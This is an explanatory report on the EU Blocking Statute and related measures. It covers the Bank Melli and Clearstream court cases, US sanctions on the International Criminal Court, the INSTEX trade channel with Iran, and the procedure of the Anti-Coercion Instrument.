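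The carmakers Peugeot and Renault and the Danish shipping company Maersk also pulled back, and Siemens stopped taking new orders. Just as the new annex was taking effect, Daimler said it had ended its activities in Iran in accordance with the applicable sanctions. It appeared to admit doing what Article 5 forbids, but no German authority is known to have fined it. In November the Belgian payment-messaging company SWIFT disconnected some Iranian banks, citing the stability and integrity of the global financial system without mentioning US law.

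EU trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Imports, which were mostly oil, fell from about €10 billion to less than €1 billion, and exports more than halved. The sanctions also pushed Iran into a recession, so some exports were lost because customers could no longer pay. The recession is a less likely explanation for the fall in oil imports. The US had given Italy and Greece six-month exemptions to keep buying Iranian oil, but their refiners stopped anyway. The Blocking Statute could not prevent this, because a refiner that turns down oil the US allows it to buy is not complying with any US prohibition.

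Companies seldom asked for permission to comply with US sanctions. Applying would reveal to the Commission that a company was thinking of breaking the law unless it got an exemption, and would invite questions about what it had done so far. It was easier to leave the sanctioned market quietly for "commercial reasons". European courts then had to decide whether a company could avoid the ban on complying by keeping its reasons to itself.

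### Bank Melli and the unexplained cancellation

Bank Melli Iran, a state-owned bank, had a branch in Hamburg that bought telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland and paid its bills on time. Telekom Deutschland's parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue in the United States. OFAC put Bank Melli on its sanctions list on 5 November 2018, and 11 days later Telekom Deutschland cancelled all the bank's contracts with immediate effect. It sent similar notices to at least four other companies in Germany with links to Iran.

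A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the lines open until the normal notice periods expired. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without stating a reason, which German law normally allows. The bank argued that the notice was unlawful under Article 5 because Telekom's only motive was to obey the US sanctions. A Hamburg appeal court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* on 21 December 2021.

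The Court of Justice held that the ban on compliance applies even if no US court or agency has ordered the company to do anything. Otherwise the statute would hardly ever apply, since foreign companies usually give in without OFAC having to write to them. The Court also held that private parties can rely on the ban in a civil case.

The Court held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with a listed US law, the burden of proof shifts to the company to show that it had another motive. The Court recognised that a customer could otherwise almost never win, because the evidence of why a company cancelled a contract is in the company's own files.

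The Court also held that a national judge may annul a cancellation that breaches Article 5, but only if this does not harm the company disproportionately. The judge must weigh the statute's purpose against the likelihood and size of the company's economic losses if the contract continues. It also counts against a company if it never asked the Commission for an authorization, and Telekom had not done so.

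### A worked example

Suppose that in 2022 the pump manufacturer has a contract to service machines at an Iranian dairy. EU law permits the work, which brings in €500,000 a year. In March, OFAC puts the dairy on its sanctions list. In April, the manufacturer gives three months' notice, as the contract allows, without explaining why.

Suppose an Iranian dairy sues a manufacturer in Germany for ending their contract. The dairy shows that it never missed a payment, that the termination notice came four weeks after the US listing, and that the manufacturer dropped its two other Iranian customers in the same week while keeping similar contracts in Turkey. This would probably shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer, which would then need evidence of a motive other than complying with US sanctions. Board minutes from January recording a decision to close its loss-making service department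 would help a great deal, but it would lose the argument if the evidence included an April memo headed "OFAC exposure".

If the manufacturer cannot prove another motive, it has breached Article 5, and the judge then considers proportionality. In the first section, the manufacturer's expected loss from defying US sanctions was €30 million. A judge who accepts that figure may well let the cancellation stand, but might be less sympathetic if the manufacturer never applied for an authorization.

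Now suppose that a small competitor has done the same thing but earns only €200,000 a year in the United States. Three years of those earnings come to €600,000, so a 5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of €30,000. A court is much more likely to annul this company's cancellation. The statute therefore most constrains companies with little to fear from US sanctions, which were the most likely to stay in Iran anyway, and least constrains companies like Total.

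A customer may also wait a long time for a ruling. The last of Telekom's notice periods ran out in January 2021, eleven months before the Court of Justice ruled. The ruling does not help an Iranian company that never had a contract, because a supplier that ignores the company's inquiry leaves hardly any evidence of its motive.

Bank Melli's case still changed the legal position. Lawyers could previously advise a company that silence about its reasons for leaving was safe, but after the case the company needed a plausible business reason, supported by documents that predated the US measure. This encourages companies to prepare better explanations, but only sometimes persuades them to stay.

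### Clearstream and the permission to comply

The other leading case shows how authorization works when a company does apply for one. Clearstream Banking, a subsidiary of the stock exchange company Deutsche Börse, is Germany's central securities depository. It holds shares for other banks and passes on the dividends, including those owed to IFIC Holding, a German company that the Iranian state indirectly owns. In November 2018 the United States put IFIC on its sanctions list, and Clearstream moved IFIC's dividends into a blocked account.

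Clearstream knew how much a US sanctions case could cost, because its sister company in Luxembourg had paid OFAC about $152 million in 2014 to settle one over securities held for Iran's central bank. It applied to the Commission, which in April 2020 authorized it to comply with certain US laws regarding IFIC's securities for 12 months, and later renewed the permission. IFIC challenged the decisions before the EU's General Court in case T-8/21, arguing that the Commission had not heard it before deciding and had considered only the damage to Clearstream.

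The General Court dismissed the case in July 2023. It held that the rules direct the Commission to consider the interests of the applicant and of the EU, and that the Commission did not have to balance these against the interests of IFIC, the company on the US list. The Commission also did not have to hear IFIC, because involving the sanctioned party could reveal that a company had applied and what it feared, which might expose the applicant to the harm it was trying to avoid.

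This is a reasonable reading of the rules, and it makes applications safer for those who need them. But IFIC was also incorporated in the EU and engaged in business that EU law allowed, and it lost access to its money with the Commission's approval. For Clearstream, the statute had become a procedure for obeying US sanctions legally. The Commission could hardly have refused without endangering an institution that much of Germany's securities market relies on, and US pressure is usually greatest on such institutions.

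### Rare penalties and an unfinished reform

The best-known attempt to punish a company for complying with US sanctions predates the Iran update. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG, which a US investment fund was about to take over, closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers. Austria opened proceedings against the bank under its penalty law, but dropped the case after BAWAG obtained a US licence to keep the customers and restored their accounts. That outcome depended on the US agreeing to grant the licence. None of the many companies that left Iran in 2018 faced similar proceedings. Clawback suits have been just as rare.

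Governments have reasons to hold back from fining companies. A fine would penalize a domestic employer already under pressure from a foreign power, for a decision that the government's own ministers may privately think sensible. It would also require proof of motive. The Court of Justice has shifted the burden of proof in civil disputes, but an authority seeking to fine a company can't rely on that shift so easily.

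In January 2021 the Commission said it would consider amending the statute to deter extraterritorial sanctions more effectively and to reduce the cost of complying with the EU's own rules. It published a first assessment that August and consulted the public from September to November. The Commission lists no later step in its account of the reform, and in 2026 the EU was still arguing about how to apply the existing text.

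The 2018 update to the annex has also outlasted the policy behind it. In September 2025 the snapback procedure restored UN sanctions on Iran, and the EU reimposed its own, including a ban on Iranian oil and a freeze on the assets of Iran's central bank and major commercial banks. In May 2026 the annex still consisted of US measures on Cuba and Iran, according to the Commission's summary. However, the statute protects only lawful trade. A refiner that refuses Iranian oil is now obeying EU law, and a company that sells food or medicine to Iran is still protected but finds it even harder to get paid.

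### Protection or a second legal risk

The statute does help some companies. Article 4 stops US judgments on Cuba from being enforced against assets in Europe, and clawback may discourage a US claimant who has property there. In June 2019 a court in The Hague relied on the statute when it ordered the Dutch software company Exact, which would otherwise have obeyed US law, to keep supplying a customer that did business with Cuba. A company that wants to stay in a sanctioned market can also remind nervous partners that the statute may force them to explain a refusal in court.

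The statute's bargaining value is less certain, because it puts no pressure on Washington if Europeans obey US sanctions despite the ban. On Cuba the statute was one of several pressures on Washington, but in 2018 the EU had to rely on it alone. The Trump administration gave Total no waiver and rejected European requests for broad exemptions.

Companies often object that the statute adds a second legal risk to the one created by US sanctions. A manufacturer that stays in Iran may lose its US business, and one that leaves may face a lawsuit at home. The statute can also discourage the trade it is supposed to protect, because companies may be less willing to enter a new market if they could be trapped in a contract when US policy changes.

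The objection is right that the statute burdens large companies, but it exaggerates the danger to them. Fines in Germany are at most €500,000, enforcement is rare, and the proportionality test favours companies with large US interests, so for them breaching the statute is a small risk compared with violating US sanctions. Smaller companies are more exposed to the risk from the statute. Tougher penalties would make the statute harder to ignore, but unless governments also protected companies from US retaliation, those penalties would mostly punish companies for a choice that Washington had forced on them.

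### US sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The Blocking Statute now faces its hardest political test in a dispute over the International Criminal Court (ICC) that has little to do with trade. The Court, based in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It has 125 member states, including all 27 EU countries. The United States and Israel have not joined, but the Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets it try their nationals for crimes committed in a member state. Washington objects that this subjects Americans to a court the United States never accepted. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) sets out the reply that any state may try foreigners for the gravest international crimes, and that states should be able to pool this power in a common court.

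President Trump signed Executive Order 14203 on 6 February 2025, less than three months after the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The order lets the government freeze the property of people who take part in cases against Americans or certain allies, and forbids US persons to give them funds or services. It also allows sanctions on foreigners who assist anyone listed. By August 2026 the United States had listed 17 people and organisations: nine judges, the prosecutor and three of his staff, a UN expert on the Palestinian territories, and three Palestinian human rights groups.

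The sanctions disrupt the judges' private lives in Europe. The French judge Nicolas Guillou has said that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed his accounts, and that Expedia cancelled his booking at a French hotel a few hours after he made it. He also had trouble paying for things, because most European bank cards run on the US networks Visa and Mastercard. Some European banks closed judges' accounts. The prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the Court. According to *U.S. Sanctions Against the ICC* (Ekwere, 2026), Court officials reported frozen access to finance and disruption to routine services in February 2026.

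The Blocking Statute could not undo all of this even if the annex included the order. Article 5 does not bind Expedia, a US company obeying US law. The statute would cover a French or Dutch bank and the European subsidiaries of US technology companies, but those subsidiaries would then face conflicting orders from the US and the EU.

It is also legally unclear whether the statute would apply. Article 1 protects people engaged in trade or capital movements between the EU and other countries, and a Dutch bank that pays a judge's salary in The Hague is not obviously doing either. The Commission could argue that the order affects such flows more widely, since the Court sends money to investigations, witnesses and victims around the world, but a bank could still dispute that the statute covers it.

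### From requests to a deadline

Slovenia asked the EU to use the statute in June 2025, after Washington had sanctioned the Slovenian judge Beti Hohler. On 7 May 2026 Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called on the Commission to activate it for the Court and the UN, with the support of his Slovenian counterpart, Robert Golob. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had consulted governments on "concrete and feasible solutions" and would not say whether it favoured the idea (Dell'Omodarme, 2026, *Spain and Slovenia are calling on the EU to block US sanctions*). Belgium and France have also asked for activation. Volt Europa, a pro-European party that supports the request, complains in its statement *When dependencies are weaponized* that the Commission had already backed away from activation in February.

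On 18 August 2026 the United States sanctioned Tomoko Akane, the Japanese judge who is president of the International Criminal Court, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer. OFAC gave others until 17 September to wind up their dealings with them, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The next day the EU said in the EEAS's *International Criminal Court* (2026) that it "deeply regrets" the decision, but it announced no measure to protect Akane and Seye.

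The United States then put the Court itself on its sanctions list on 9 October. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC." The same day, OFAC issued four licences that allow some dealings to continue. They cover certain transactions with the Court, telecommunications and business software, pensions, and detainees, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026) on the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions. The licence for transactions needed to keep the Court running or to wind it down expires on 7 April 2027, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported in *США временно разрешили ряд финопераций с МУС* (2026).

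The Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that European banks and other suppliers could drop the Court during the six months, and says the Coalition has already documented overcompliance in Europe. The Coalition, a network of more than 2,500 civil society groups, wants the Commission to add the order to the annex immediately. The chairs of five European Parliament bodies have made the same demand.

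On 19 October the Commission's spokesperson said that using the statute to protect the ICC remained "on the table" but that there was no date for doing so, according to Palestine News Network's *EU weighs activating Blocking Statute to protect the ICC against US sanctions* (2026). On 9 November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it a last resort, as EconoTimes reported in *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). The EU has welcomed Washington's readiness to discuss its concerns and is looking for other ways to keep the Court working. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, had also called the statute a last resort in September. After the October sanctions his government pressed Brussels to prepare protective measures and insisted that the Netherlands could not protect the Court alone, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Foreign Minister urges EU backing for ICC* (2026).

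The threat of using the statute probably worries European banks more than it worries Washington, which weakens the case for holding it back. The threat may matter more to US technology companies with subsidiaries in Ireland, Luxembourg and elsewhere, since facing conflicting EU and US laws would give them a reason to lobby for an exemption. The Coalition fears that the EU will instead get the sanctions lifted by accepting limits on the Court's jurisdiction or on particular investigations.

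Opinions differ on how much activating the statute would achieve. TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps* argues that the statute risks being largely symbolic because the EU cannot make its companies put European law above access to the US market. Opinio Juris' *The Power and Responsibility of the EU to Protect the ICC* (2025) argues instead that the EU is large enough to organise a response that the Court's supporters could not manage separately.

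The record on Iran supports the sceptics, but the Court is easier to protect than a national economy. It is in the EU, it can pay most of its staff and suppliers in euros, and it needs only a few banks and technology companies to stay. In that respect its case resembles the 1982 pipeline dispute, except that the banks could now lose their dollar accounts. Activating the statute would give the banks and technology companies a legal reason to keep serving the Court and penalize them if they stopped, but it would not compensate them if Washington carried out its threat.

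Three of the Court's judges are suing the US government to overturn the order and the sanctions against them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. A US court could therefore still settle part of the dispute. Pressure has continued in Europe, where the European Parliament adopted a resolution on 25 November condemning coercion against international courts. The vote was 438 to 168, with 38 abstentions, according to *ELi strateegia rahvusvahelise õigusemõistmise kaitsmiseks* on the vote-tracking site Votemap. By early December the Commission had not announced a decision.

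Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to act before the US licence expires in April 2027. Governments and Parliament normally have two months to object to a delegated act, so the Commission would have to adopt one by early February for the ban on compliance to be in force when the licence expires.

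## INSTEX, the European payment channel for trade with Iran, 2018–2023

The Blocking Statute forbade European companies to obey the US sanctions on Iran, but an exporter that wanted to keep selling to Iran still needed a bank willing to accept payments from its customers there. By June 2019 the German economy ministry's contact point for companies had received 414 inquiries about Iran, of which 186 concerned payments and 85 concerned the US sanctions directly, according to the government's answers in the Bundestag's *Wirksamkeit des Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges* (2019). France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) tried to solve the payment problem with a state-owned company, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX), which completed one transaction in four years.

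### Why exporters could not get paid

An Iranian company that imports European medicine normally buys euros from Iran's central bank and has its own bank send them to the exporter's bank. US sanctions exempted food and medicine, but payments for them still failed because importers often did not receive their euros on time and European banks hesitated to take money from Iran, according to a policy brief excerpted in The Iran Primer's *Europeans Launch Iran Trade Mechanism*.

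SWIFT made trade with Iran harder when it disconnected Iranian banks in November 2018. Its messaging network linked more than 10,000 banks and carried about 26 million messages a day, according to DW's *SWIFT slows Trump's Iran sanctions* (2018). A bank outside the network has to arrange each payment more slowly, which gives other banks one more reason to refuse. US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that SWIFT would also cut off Iran's central bank, but that humanitarian payments to banks not on the US sanctions list could still use the network, according to JNS's *SWIFT to disconnect from Central Bank of Iran*. This exemption helped little, because the United States had targeted every major Iranian bank, as a former US official pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Europe wants to establish a trade conduit with Iran*.

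SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in March 2012 to comply with an EU decision (Swift 2012). When it disconnected Iranian banks again in 2018, it acted under US pressure and despite EU protests, according to the Dutch research institute Clingendael. In August 2018 the EU changed the mandate of the European Investment Bank, which EU governments own, so that the bank could lend in Iran. Erästö (2020) reports in *European Non-Proliferation Diplomacy in the Shadow of Secondary Sanctions* that the bank considered such lending too risky. It raised money on US financial markets and needed to keep its access to them.

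### Matched payments

INSTEX was meant to avoid payments between Europe and Iran by matching sales in opposite directions. It was based in Paris and had a mirror company in Tehran, the Special Trade and Finance Instrument (STFI). Aftalion, who interviewed Iranian, German and EU officials in late 2019, writes in *INSTEX, a Game Changer?* that Europe and Iran worked out the model together.

Suppose a German company sells €1 million of insulin to a distributor in Tehran, while an Iranian grower sells €1 million of pistachios to a Dutch importer. The German company sends INSTEX documents about its customer and the final user. INSTEX approves the sale, records it in a ledger and matches it with a purchase of similar value in the other direction, in this case the pistachios. The Dutch importer then pays its €1 million to INSTEX, which passes the money to the German company. In Tehran, the distributor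 pays the equivalent in rials to STFI, INSTEX's Iranian counterpart, which passes it to the grower. Both sellers have then been paid without any money moving between Europe and Iran.

The arrangement still required European banks, since the Dutch and German companies had to use their own accounts. But the German company's bank would receive money from the Netherlands through INSTEX, which three large European states owned. Senior diplomats from all three sat on its supervisory board, so Washington would have had to sanction an arm of allied governments to stop the payments.

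Now suppose that the insulin order is worth €3 million and the pistachio order is still worth €1 million.

| Invented figures | Equal sales | Europe sells more |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin sold to Iran | €1 million | €3 million |
| Pistachios sold to Europe | €1 million | €1 million |
| Euros paid into INSTEX | €1 million | €1 million |
| Euros owed to the German company | €1 million | €3 million |
| Shortfall in Paris | none | €2 million |
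| Unused rials in Tehran | none | worth €2 million |

INSTEX can pay the German company only a third of what it is owed. STFI has spare rials, but sending them to Paris would require the kind of cross-border payment the two companies were set up to avoid. A German manufacturer would also have little use for them.

Europe's actual trade with Iran, excluding oil, was at least as lopsided. In the first 11 months of 2017 the EU sold Iran €298 million of food and bought €292 million, so payments for food would have matched almost perfectly. But it sold €851 million of medicine and medical devices and bought only €27 million. Matching payments for imports against payments for exports could therefore have covered about 28% of the EU's sales of these goods.

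Iran's oil sales to Europe used to offset what it bought from Europe. Energy made up almost 90% of the EU's imports from Iran in 2017, the Los Angeles Times reported. France bought €2.3 billion of Iranian goods that year and sold Iran €1.5 billion. In the first quarter of 2019, it bought €5 million and sold €91 million. The E3 together bought €65 million in that quarter and sold €480 million, so even if every importer had paid through INSTEX, those payments could have covered less than a seventh of the E3's exports to Iran.

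### From oil to a single medical sale

The original plan included oil. In September 2018 the foreign ministers of the E3, China, Russia and Iran met under an EU chair and backed a special company for payments related to Iran's exports "(including oil)" and imports, according to the EEAS's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018). When the E3 announced on 31 January 2019 that they had set up INSTEX, they had narrowed its initial focus to medicine, medical devices and food, which the United States already allowed. The French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, called INSTEX "a political act".

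Iran set up STFI in April. Iran's central bank governor, Abdolnaser Hemmati, accepted that INSTEX might start with unsanctioned goods but said it should later cover everything the nuclear agreement permitted, according to Iran International. The country's ambassador to the UN compared a mechanism without money to "a beautiful car without fuel".

Some US officials at first thought INSTEX might be a useful channel for humanitarian trade, but they lost the argument. On 7 May 2019 Sigal Mandelker, the Treasury official responsible for sanctions, wrote to INSTEX's president, Per Fischer, that breaking US sanctions could cut it off from the US financial system. An unnamed US official said the threat extended to businesses, government officials and staff who helped Iran evade sanctions, according to a Bloomberg report carried in AJOT's *U.S warns Europe that its Iran workaround could face sanctions*.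 In July the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington group that supported the sanctions, asked the Treasury in its *Letter on New Iran Trade Vehicle* (2019) to examine whether STFI itself qualified for sanctions. Listing the Iranian company would have been less confrontational, since it could have crippled INSTEX without targeting a European government.

INSTEX also struggled to keep a leader. Fischer left, partly because US officials had portrayed the company as a way to break sanctions. Bernd Erbel, a retired German ambassador, was due to replace him but withdrew after the newspaper Bild reported on his controversial comments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Mechanism to Allow Trade with Iran Hits a Snag*. Another former German diplomat, Michael Bock, took over and hired the first real team. In November 2019 Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden announced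 that they would become shareholders, and Spain joined later, bringing the total to ten states.

In June 2019 the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, said that INSTEX was processing its first transactions. Aftalion found this meant only that buyers and sellers had expressed interest. The first sale was completed in March 2020, when a German company exported about €500,000 of blood-treatment products. Iran was then suffering the region's worst outbreak of COVID-19, which made European governments keener to help. No second sale followed, and the shareholders voted to liquidate INSTEX on 9 March 2023.

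This one sale equalled roughly 0.01% of the EU's goods trade with Iran in 2019. Most of the companies still trading with Iran had found other ways to get paid. Some were already offsetting their own purchases against their own sales, which is how INSTEX was supposed to work.

### Why there was no second transaction

In a joint statement published by the UK government, *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), the E3 said that Iran had agreed to one transaction and then deliberately blocked all the others for political reasons. The German government had given parliament a similar account six months earlier in the Bundestag's *Die Zweckgesellschaft INSTEX zur Sicherstellung des deutsch-iranischen Handels* (2022). It said that STFI had approved nothing since the first sale, although inquiries from companies suggested possible business of about €1 billion a year.

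Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, replied that Iran had cooperated in good faith and that Europe had lacked determination. Financial Tribune's *Europe's Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure* reports his complaint that European governments had put no funds or long-term credit into INSTEX. But he also said that Iran had never relied on INSTEX and traded through other channels, which seems to fit the E3's description of an unwilling partner better than his claim of good faith.

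Iran had reasons to be unwilling to use INSTEX. The channel brought it no new money, since every euro paid to a European exporter would be one an Iranian exporter had already earned. Each sale would also have let the E3 argue that they were keeping their side of the nuclear agreement while Iran's oil went unsold. Still, Iranian obstruction accounts mainly for the lack of sales after March 2020. INSTEX had already taken 14 months to complete its first sale, and much of that delay was Europe's fault.

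Kanaani's complaint about credit is accurate. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron proposed lending Iran $15 billion against future oil exports and putting the money into INSTEX, but only with US approval, which the Europeans did not have. The E3 also discussed using the overflight fees that airlines owed Iran, but did not reach an agreement. The lack of credit limited how large INSTEX could become, but it does not explain why INSTEX stopped at one sale. If E3 importers had paid through INSTEX for the €65 million of Iranian goods they bought in the first quarter of 2019, the money would have covered about 130 sales of that size.

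Analysts have put more emphasis on how little the European governments committed. Esfandyar Batmanghelidj, who co-wrote the first public paper proposing such a company, puts most of the blame on them in Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. At first the foreign ministries ran INSTEX through officials who were often very junior and knew little about trade with Iran. When these officials asked finance ministries and central banks for help, colleagues who did not want to weaken US sanctions often resisted. The governments provided little capital and never found a way to supply the euros that INSTEX needed to cover Europe's trade surplus.

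Richard Nephew, a former US sanctions official, thought INSTEX's design was mistaken because the United States had "scared everyone", not only the banks. The design assumed that companies wanted to trade with Iran and that only frightened banks stood in the way. His argument is convincing for large companies. Clingendael estimates that European firms gave up at least €38 billion in deals and profits when they left Iran, and most of them had far more to lose in the United States. The argument is less convincing for smaller exporters of medicine and food, if INSTEX's own estimate of demand was roughly right.

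The Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement, launched in February 2020, offers a partial test of how much the fear of US sanctions mattered. It had Washington's consent and shared data about the companies involved with US authorities, which INSTEX refused to do, so a bank using it had much less to fear. Yet the German government understood that it had handled only a small number of transactions by September 2022, according to the Bundestag's *Die Nuklearvereinbarung mit dem Iran*. Erästö notes that such channels involved long negotiations with OFAC and intrusive demands for information. US permission therefore did not produce much trade either, though the Swiss scheme handled more than INSTEX's single sale.

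It is hard to say how far the US threats damaged INSTEX directly. The German government told parliament that Washington had not pressed it to stop INSTEX from working. That answer covered only pressure on the government, although the question also concerned threats to INSTEX's staff, and Mandelker had written to the company itself. Washington never imposed sanctions on INSTEX, but it had little need to while INSTEX avoided everything the United States objected to.

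Iran's refusal most likely stopped the second sale, and Europe's failure to fund INSTEX had probably left Iran with little to lose by refusing. Iran did not breach the nuclear limits until a year after the US withdrawal, and Nephew suggested that INSTEX had at least persuaded it to wait. An Iranian official denied this to Aftalion. The timing suggests that INSTEX deserves little credit for the delay, because Iran announced its first step away from the agreement in May 2019, just over three months after the company was founded.

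### What a working channel would have needed

INSTEX needed state money to pay exporters when Iranian sales fell short. If the €1 billion a year it estimated had all been European exports, and Iranian goods had covered 28% of them as in 2017, governments would have had to advance about €720 million a year. Iran would normally have repaid this from oil revenue, but without oil the loans would have kept growing and the governments would in effect have been paying for Iran's imports. This helps explain why finance ministries disliked the idea and why extra capital alone would not have been enough.

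INSTEX also needed a bank that US threats could not deter, meaning one with no dollar business, US investors or US branches. In 2021 it began seeking a French banking licence, which could have made it a state-owned bank for payments to heavily sanctioned countries. Its board gave provisional approval, but the project was halted in early 2022. The United States could still have put such a bank on its sanctions list, and other European banks might then have refused to deal with it. The shareholders would have had to press their central banks to keep it connected, but the central banks were among the institutions that had resisted helping INSTEX from the start.

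Most of all, INSTEX needed someone to buy Iranian oil. Bock told Erästö that INSTEX could legally have handled oil, but that European banks would have stopped cooperating if it went against US sanctions. Large oil companies would not have risked their US business. Governments would probably have had to buy the oil themselves, arrange tankers and insurance, and find a refinery with no US ties. Even China, which was more willing to ignore the sanctions, bought some of its Iranian oil through Malaysia so it could deny it. China's official trade with Iran fell by 30 to 40% between the summers of 2018 and 2019, according to Clingendael.

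According to Nephew, extending INSTEX to sanctioned goods would have meant a fight with Washington, which the E3 had ruled out. They soon had evidence that such a fight might spread to other trade. In January 2020 the Trump administration threatened a 25% tariff on European cars unless the E3 formally accused Iran of breaking the nuclear agreement, according to a Washington Post report cited by members of the Bundestag. The E3 made the accusation days later and said it had nothing to do with US pressure. The car exports at risk were worth far more to the E3, or at least to Germany, than any trade INSTEX could have handled.

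### Snapback and the end of the policy

The E3 set up INSTEX to preserve the nuclear agreement, but they later ended what remained of that agreement themselves. The 2015 UN resolution endorsing the agreement included a snapback procedure. If a participant reported that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not veto the return of sanctions, while any Western permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted. The E3 started the procedure in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned the following month.

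On 29 September 2025 the EU restored its own sanctions as well. Besides the oil ban and the asset freezes, they prohibit imports of Iranian gas and petrochemicals, exports of key energy equipment, and transfers of funds between EU and Iranian banks, according to the law firm Steptoe. Companies generally had until 1 January 2026 to finish contracts they had signed before 30 September 2025.

The EU's goods trade with Iran was still worth €4.5 billion in 2024, with exports of €3.7 billion and imports of €0.8 billion. A new INSTEX would therefore run short of euros, as the old one did, and EU law now forbids the oil purchases that could have made up the difference.

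## How the EU Anti-Coercion Instrument works

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect on 27 December 2023, lets the EU put pressure on a foreign government that uses trade or investment to force a political decision on the EU or one of its members. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services and many other restrictions. The earlier Blocking Statute and INSTEX were attempts to keep European companies trading with countries under US sanctions, and neither did much harm to the United States.

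### Why the EU turned to retaliation

Discussions of the instrument began after the first Trump administration put tariffs on European steel and aluminium and threatened sanctions against European companies involved in building Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Anti Coercion Instrument*. The EU could answer the tariffs with its own, but it had no comparable answer to the sanctions threat, because adding the US law to the Blocking Statute would only have forbidden the companies to comply with it. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, described this gap in *Defending Europe’s Economic Sovereignty* and proposed a design for a new law in *Measured response* in June 2021.

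China's dispute with Lithuania then made closing this gap urgent. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" rather than one under the customary name "Taipei". China recalled its ambassador, restricted Lithuanian goods and pressed companies elsewhere in Europe not to use Lithuanian components. A German manufacturer that used Lithuanian parts therefore risked its Chinese sales, much as the pump manufacturer in the first section risked its American ones. ECFR's *Tough trade* warned that China, which had threatened European companies in 2020 and punished some in 2021, was now interfering in the EU's own market. Much of the pressure was informal and therefore hard to challenge. The EU took China to the WTO but dropped the case in late 2025, after trade had resumed, according to *Trump's Greenland threat pushes Brussels toward its economic 'Article 5'* (Hajdari, 2026).

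The Commission proposed the new law in December 2021, and Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in June 2023. They treated it as trade policy, for which a qualified majority of governments is enough. EU foreign-policy sanctions need unanimity, so one government friendly to the coercing country could block them. Only the EU can set trade policy, so Lithuania could not have retaliated with tariffs of its own.

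### What counts as coercion

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines economic coercion in Article 2 as a third country applying or threatening a measure affecting trade or investment in order to prevent or obtain "a particular act" by the EU or a member state, thereby interfering in their legitimate sovereign choices. A threat must be credible to count. The measure can be any action or omission that international law attributes to the foreign state, so an unwritten instruction to customs officers is enough. The act it seeks to prevent or obtain can be a law or just a public statement of position.

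The Commission and the Council must also consider five factors:

- how severe, broad, frequent and long-lasting the measure is, and how much pressure it creates
- whether the country has a pattern of such interference, including against others
- how far the measure intrudes on an area of EU or national sovereignty
- whether the country has a legitimate concern that is internationally recognised
- whether it first made serious attempts, in good faith, to settle the matter through negotiation or a court

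In 2020 the US threatened to tax European cars unless the E3 accused Iran of breaking the nuclear agreement. That threat would have fitted this definition closely, because the US was using trade to obtain a specific act of foreign policy. Washington could have pointed to nuclear proliferation as a legitimate concern, but that is only one of the five factors. President Bush's steel tariffs would not have qualified, because he imposed them to protect US steelmakers and did not demand any decision from Europe.

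### The procedure

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | Commission | Normally 4 months |
| Find that it is coercion | Council, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally 10 at most |
| Hold talks and decide whether to respond | Commission | Indicative period, normally up to 6 months |
| Adopt response measures | Commission, with a committee of national representatives | None fixed |
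| Apply the measures | Commission | Normally within 3 months of adoption |
| Evaluate the measures | Commission | Within 6 months of their end |

The Commission can start an examination on its own initiative or at the request of others, such as a government or a company, but it does not have to. If it finds coercion, it sends the Council a proposal explaining why. The Council can amend the proposal and can also decide to ask the foreign country for reparation, which the EU may pass on to the companies that suffered losses. This resembles the clawback in the Blocking Statute, except that the EU makes the claim and directs it at the government responsible.

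After the Council's finding, the Commission must ask the country to stop the coercion and give it an adequate opportunity for talks, which can include mediation or an agreement to go to an international court. The EU may adopt measures only if these efforts do not end the coercion within a reasonable time and a response is necessary and in the EU's interest. The Commission must also consult the European companies and trade unions that could be affected.

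The committee votes by qualified majority under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). The Commission must adopt the measures if a qualified majority supports them and may not adopt them if a qualified majority opposes them. Often neither side has enough votes. The Commission can normally adopt the measures anyway, but the Anti-Coercion Instrument forbids this. The Commission can then change the draft or take it to an appeal committee, where the ordinary rule appears to apply, so that only a qualified majority against the measures would stop them.

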